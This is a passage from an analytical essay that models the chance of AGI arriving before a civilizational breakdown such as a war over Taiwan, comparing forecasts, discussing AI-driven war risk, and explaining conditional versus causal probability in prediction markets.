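| a = 5% | 71% | 32% | 21% |
| a = 20% | 99% | 3% | 80% |
| 80% credence in a = 20%, 20% in a = 1% | 84% | 18% | 22% |

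An annual rate of 5% means a 50% chance of AGI by about 2040. A rate of 20% means a 50% chance by the spring of 2030, a little earlier than the Metaculus median. Someone certain of the 20% rate should find the breakdown condition roughly right, because almost nothing except a breakdown could prevent AGI for 25 years.

The third row describes someone who mostly agrees but thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research is about to get much harder. That doubt reduces the 80% to 22%. At the fast rate, AGI nearly always arrives by 2051, so the slow rate accounts for 87% of the futures without AGI by then, although the forecaster initially gave it only a 20% chance. If this forecaster reached 2051 without AGI, the best explanation would be that AGI had turned out to be hard.

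The forecaster has to work out the results for each of the two rates separately and then average those results. Averaging the rates first and putting 16.2% into the formula gives a 4% chance of no AGI, with breakdown first in 66% of those cases. Both figures are badly wrong because the average rate doesn't stay at 16.2%. Each year without AGI makes the fast rate less believable, and by 2051 the average would have fallen to about 1.6%.

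With these two rates, breakdown becomes the more likely explanation for AGI not having arrived only if the forecaster is at least 97% sure of the fast rate. With a single AGI rate, a, that rate has to be at least about 13% a year, which means a 96% chance of AGI within 25 years if breakdown were impossible.

So the breakdown condition holds, even approximately, only for someone who is already very confident of fast progress. It is therefore circular to argue that AGI must be close because only a catastrophe could delay it for decades. The 80% in the second row comes from assuming that a = 20%.

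### Whether the breakdown made the difference

In Vinge's futures, breakdown came first but was not the reason AGI was missing. The same is true of some of the 68 futures here in which breakdown came first. When breakdown is possible, 321 of the 1,000 futures have no AGI. If it were impossible, 287 still would not. Breakdown therefore made the difference in 34 futures, which is 11% of those without AGI and about half the number in which it came first. For the undecided forecaster in the third row, breakdown came first in 22% of the futures without AGI and made the difference in 12%. For someone certain of the fast rate, the two shares are nearly equal, at 80% and 78%.

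### When AI development recovers

Most breakdowns would not stop AI development for 25 years. A more realistic version sets b at the full 2% and has each breakdown stop the work for eight years, the upper end of the estimate for Taiwan's chips. After that, AGI has the same yearly chance as before. (The calculation ignores second breakdowns.)

| View of AI progress | No AGI after 25 years | Breakdown came first | Breakdown made the difference |
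|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5% | 33% | 48% | 14% |
| a = 20% | 2% | 74% | 57% |
| 80% credence in a = 20%, 20% in a = 1% | 17% | 43% | 7% |

The last two columns are shares of the futures without AGI. Breakdowns are four times as common as in the first model, so they come before AGI more often on the first and third views. But on the third view they explain little of AGI's absence, because in most of the futures without AGI, the slow rate was correct and AGI would have been late with or without a war.

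Recovery also allows the survival condition to fail. AGI still arrives by 2051 in 87% of the futures that have a breakdown first if a is 20%, in 32% if a is 5%, and in 7% if a is 1%. People who think AGI is nearly inevitable within 25 years therefore have good reason to accept the breakdown condition, but less reason to accept the survival condition, because they should expect AI development to survive most wars. People who think AGI is very difficult should accept the survival condition, at least roughly, and reject the breakdown condition.

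Even an eight-year halt may be too severe an assumption, because a breakdown might not stop everyone. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical war over Taiwan in which economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble while China's AI industry becomes the world's strongest by 2030. A reply argues that losing trade with each other, or attacks on their power grids, would delay both countries. If development continued at half speed for eight years, the loss would be only four years of work.

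### The Metaculus forecast for 2050

In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), which had 99 forecasters, gave a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor "a major global conflict". Whether this low figure supports the breakdown condition depends on the chance of AGI.

Suppose AGI by 2050 is 90% likely, and that half of the remaining 10% of futures are peaceful while the other half involve conflict. Then even if every conflict counts as a breakdown and prevents AGI, the breakdown condition fails in half of the futures without AGI.

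Now suppose AGI by 2050 is 40% likely, as the Forecasting Research Institute's medians roughly imply. Then there is a 60% chance of no AGI, and only 5 of those 60 percentage points can be peaceful. The chance of a major conflict by 2050 is therefore at least 55%, two and a half times the 22% that Metaculus forecasters gave in September 2026 for a world war by 2050. "Major global conflict" could include smaller wars than the Metaculus question does, but they would have to be very likely to account for the difference.

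Someone who accepts the 40% and the 22% should reject the 5%, because even if conflict happened only in futures without AGI, at least 38% of futures would have neither AGI nor conflict. If AGI and conflict were unrelated, the figure would be 47%.

The same arithmetic can run in the other direction. If the 5% and the 22% are both right, the chance of AGI by 2050 has to be at least 73%, and about 94% if the two events are unrelated. A 90% chance of AGI fits both forecasts, with these results:

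| | Conflict by 2050 | No conflict by 2050 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI by 2050** | 17% | 73% | 90% |
| **No AGI by 2050** | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Total** | 22% | 78% | 100% |

In this table, AGI arrives by 2050 in 77% of the futures with a conflict and in 94% of those without one. In some of the 77%, AGI arrives before the conflict.

The 5% deserves limited weight. In October 2024, when the median was also 5%, Metaculus showed a mean of 16.2%, so some forecasters must have given much higher numbers. Someone who agrees with the mean can't consistently put AGI by 2050 above 84%. The 5% and the 22% also come from different groups, and nobody had to make the two answers consistent.

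### If AI progress makes war more likely

The models so far treat the risk of breakdown as unrelated to AI, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to make war more likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that a rival might risk nuclear war if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that American AI would soon threaten its survival.

A rival might doubt that AI can give one country such dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest think these doubts would make it easier for the United States to reassure its rivals. They add that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive war is. *Superintelligence Strategy* is at the high end, and work by the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette is at the low end.

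In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A war to keep a monopoly would come too late to delay the world's first AGI, because the state would already have it. Burdette and three co-authors were similarly reassuring in an article on six ways AI could cause a war. RAND summarized the article as telling readers not to lose sleep.

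AI could also make it harder to contain smaller wars. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) divide the risk into four steps that all have to happen: a smaller war starts, great powers join on opposite sides, the fighting escalates, and attempts to calm it fail. They argue that AI could make great powers more likely to join, speed up decisions, and spread disinformation that makes it harder for governments to communicate in a crisis. There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so there are many wars that could escalate this way. However, their probabilities express how confident they are that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise, so a forecaster can't simply add them to b.

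As an invented example of this feedback, suppose the approach of AGI adds 2.5% a year to the risk of a war that halts AI until T, but only in the three years before AGI would have arrived. That comes to about a 7% chance of derailment whether those three years begin in 2028 or 2048, while ordinary risk grows with the length of the wait. If b is 0.5% a year, the feedback raises the total chance of derailment from 2.5% to 9.5% if AGI is five years away, and from 12% to 18% if it is 25 years away. So the feedback matters most, in relative terms, to people who expect AGI soon.

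For the undecided forecaster in the first table, adding this feedback raises the share of no-AGI futures in which breakdown came first from 22% to 41%. This large increase depends on every such war preventing AGI until 2051. If development recovered after eight years, the effect would be far smaller.

The length of the dangerous period is also uncertain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If racing is the main danger, the extra risk has already begun, and current forecasts of war should include some of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the risk by making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, so that an attack would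 disrupt less. This would probably reduce both the chance of an attack and the delay if one happened.

Forecasters don't seem to expect much feedback. By September 2025, the Metaculus forecast of a world war by five years after AGI had fallen to 8%, based on 60 forecasters. If that covers roughly ten years, it is about 0.8% a year, slightly below the 1.1% a year implied by the 22% forecast for 2050. However, on a question written by will_aldred (2024), Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI, so they expect AGI to unsettle relations between nuclear powers. Only 34 people had answered that question, and most of the danger would come too late to delay AGI.

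Double counting is a serious risk. Kempkey and her co-authors warn that several of their pathways depend on the spread of AI capabilities, so adding the pathways together could count the same cause more than once. Metaculus's world-war forecast already includes whatever risk its forecasters attribute to AI, so someone who takes b from that forecast and then adds a separate allowance for AI-driven war would count much of that risk twice.

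### Conditional probability and cause

War and AGI could be linked even if neither caused the other. For example, rapid AI progress might bring AGI sooner and also frighten governments into war. The table gives invented numbers for AGI by 2040, assuming that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow.

| AI progress | Chance of war | AGI by 2040 without a war | AGI by 2040 with a war |
|---|---|---|---|
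| Fast | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Slow | 5% | 20% | 10% |

War makes AGI less likely in both rows. Yet across all the futures combined, AGI arrives by 2040 in 50% of those with a war and 47% of those without one. The figure is higher with a war because war usually occurs when progress is fast, and fast progress often leads to AGI despite the war.

To find the effect of war, the forecaster has to hold the speed of progress fixed. If someone could prevent every war, the chance of AGI by 2040 would be 50%, the average of 80% and 20%. If someone made war certain, it would be 35%, the average of 60% and 10%. So war reduces the chance of AGI by 15 points, even though AGI is 3 points more likely in futures with war than in futures without it. Statisticians write P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A if someone makes B happen, to distinguish it from P(A | B), the chance of A in futures where B happens for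 whatever reason.

A different common cause could make a depression seem to reduce the chance of AGI more than it does. A crash in AI shares might both start a depression and end funding for AI research. AGI would then be rare in futures with a depression, but partly because of the crash rather than the depression itself. If a government prevented the depression by rescuing banks and supporting employment, AI companies might still have no money.

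People who study prediction markets have argued about this problem for years. In a conditional market, traders bet on one event and get their money back unless another event happens. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, describes one from 2022, which put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. One explanation for the gap is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian aircraft. Another is that declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so might take other risks. The market price combines both effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the winner of an American presidential election has no effect on the risk of nuclear attack, yet the risk is one in three if one candidate wins and one in four if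 the other does.

Markets could give causal answers if someone chose the condition at random. Randomness also helps in decision markets, where a decision depends on the prices of conditional markets. If the decision-maker always picks the option with the best price, traders don't always have a reason to bet honestly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution that gives every option some chance of being chosen and adjusts the payouts to match. Researchers can't use this method to study war, because a government would have to decide at random whether to start one.

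Dynomight's other remedies are more practical. Forecasters could estimate the probability of AGI by 2040 if there is a war in 2027. The early date rules out AGI's arrival as a cause of the war, though fast AI progress could still cause both. Forecasters could also give separate estimates for fast and slow progress, as in the table, although it is hard to list every common cause. The best option may be to ask about an event unrelated to AI, such as an earthquake that closes Taiwan's chip factories for two years. Earthquakes don't happen more often when AI is advancing quickly, so a forecast of AGI by 2040 given such an earthquake would come close to measuring the effect of losing the chips. It would leave out the other effects of a war, such as sanctions and military spending.

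People disagree about whether the distinction undermines these markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that conditional markets can't be trusted to show what a decision would cause, and that changing the payouts alone can't fix this. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make government decisions, replied that prices converge on the conditional estimate that wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate too. But he had warned in 2013 that prices could be distorted when decision-makers knew things that traders didn't.

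This disagreement mostly doesn't matter for forecasting when AGI will arrive. The overall probability is P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B), which uses ordinary conditional probabilities. In the example it comes to 48%, whatever caused the wars. But someone deciding how much to spend on protecting the chip supply needs the causal figure.

The competing-risks model has the same division. If a and b are the correct rates for futures in which neither event has happened yet, the figures for which event comes first are right even when the events share a cause. The figures for how often breakdown changed the outcome are less secure, because they depend on what would have happened without it. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) describes a theorem that for any set of linked risks, there is a set of unlinked ones with the same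 observed rates. Records of which event came first and when, even for a thousand civilizations, would therefore not be enough on their own to tell whether the two were linked. A forecaster has to decide that from other evidence, such as why governments start wars.

### A procedure for forecasters

The steps below use one more invented example, with late 2051 as the date.

1. Choose the date, and write a testable definition of AGI and of breakdown.
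2. Check whether the AGI forecast already allows for breakdown. If it does, don't subtract the risk again.
3. Write down several possible rates for AGI, with a credence for each. The example uses 50% for a rate of 20% a year, 30% for 5% and 20% for 1%.
4. Estimate the yearly risk of breakdown and how long AI development would stop. The example uses 2% a year and eight years.
5. Decide whether AI progress itself adds to the risk. If the estimate in step 4 already includes wars over AI, as Metaculus's forecast does, add nothing. The example adds nothing.
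6. Work out the results for each AGI rate, and only then average them. In the example, AGI arrives by 2051 in 73% of futures, compared with 75% if breakdown were impossible. Breakdown came first in 45% of the futures without AGI and made the difference in 9%.
7. Compare the results with other forecasts of the same events, including joint ones, and look for combinations that can't all be true.
8. Change the least certain inputs and repeat. If every breakdown halted AI until 2051, the 73% would fall to 66%. If the 20% credence in the slowest rate moved to the fastest, it would rise to 89%.
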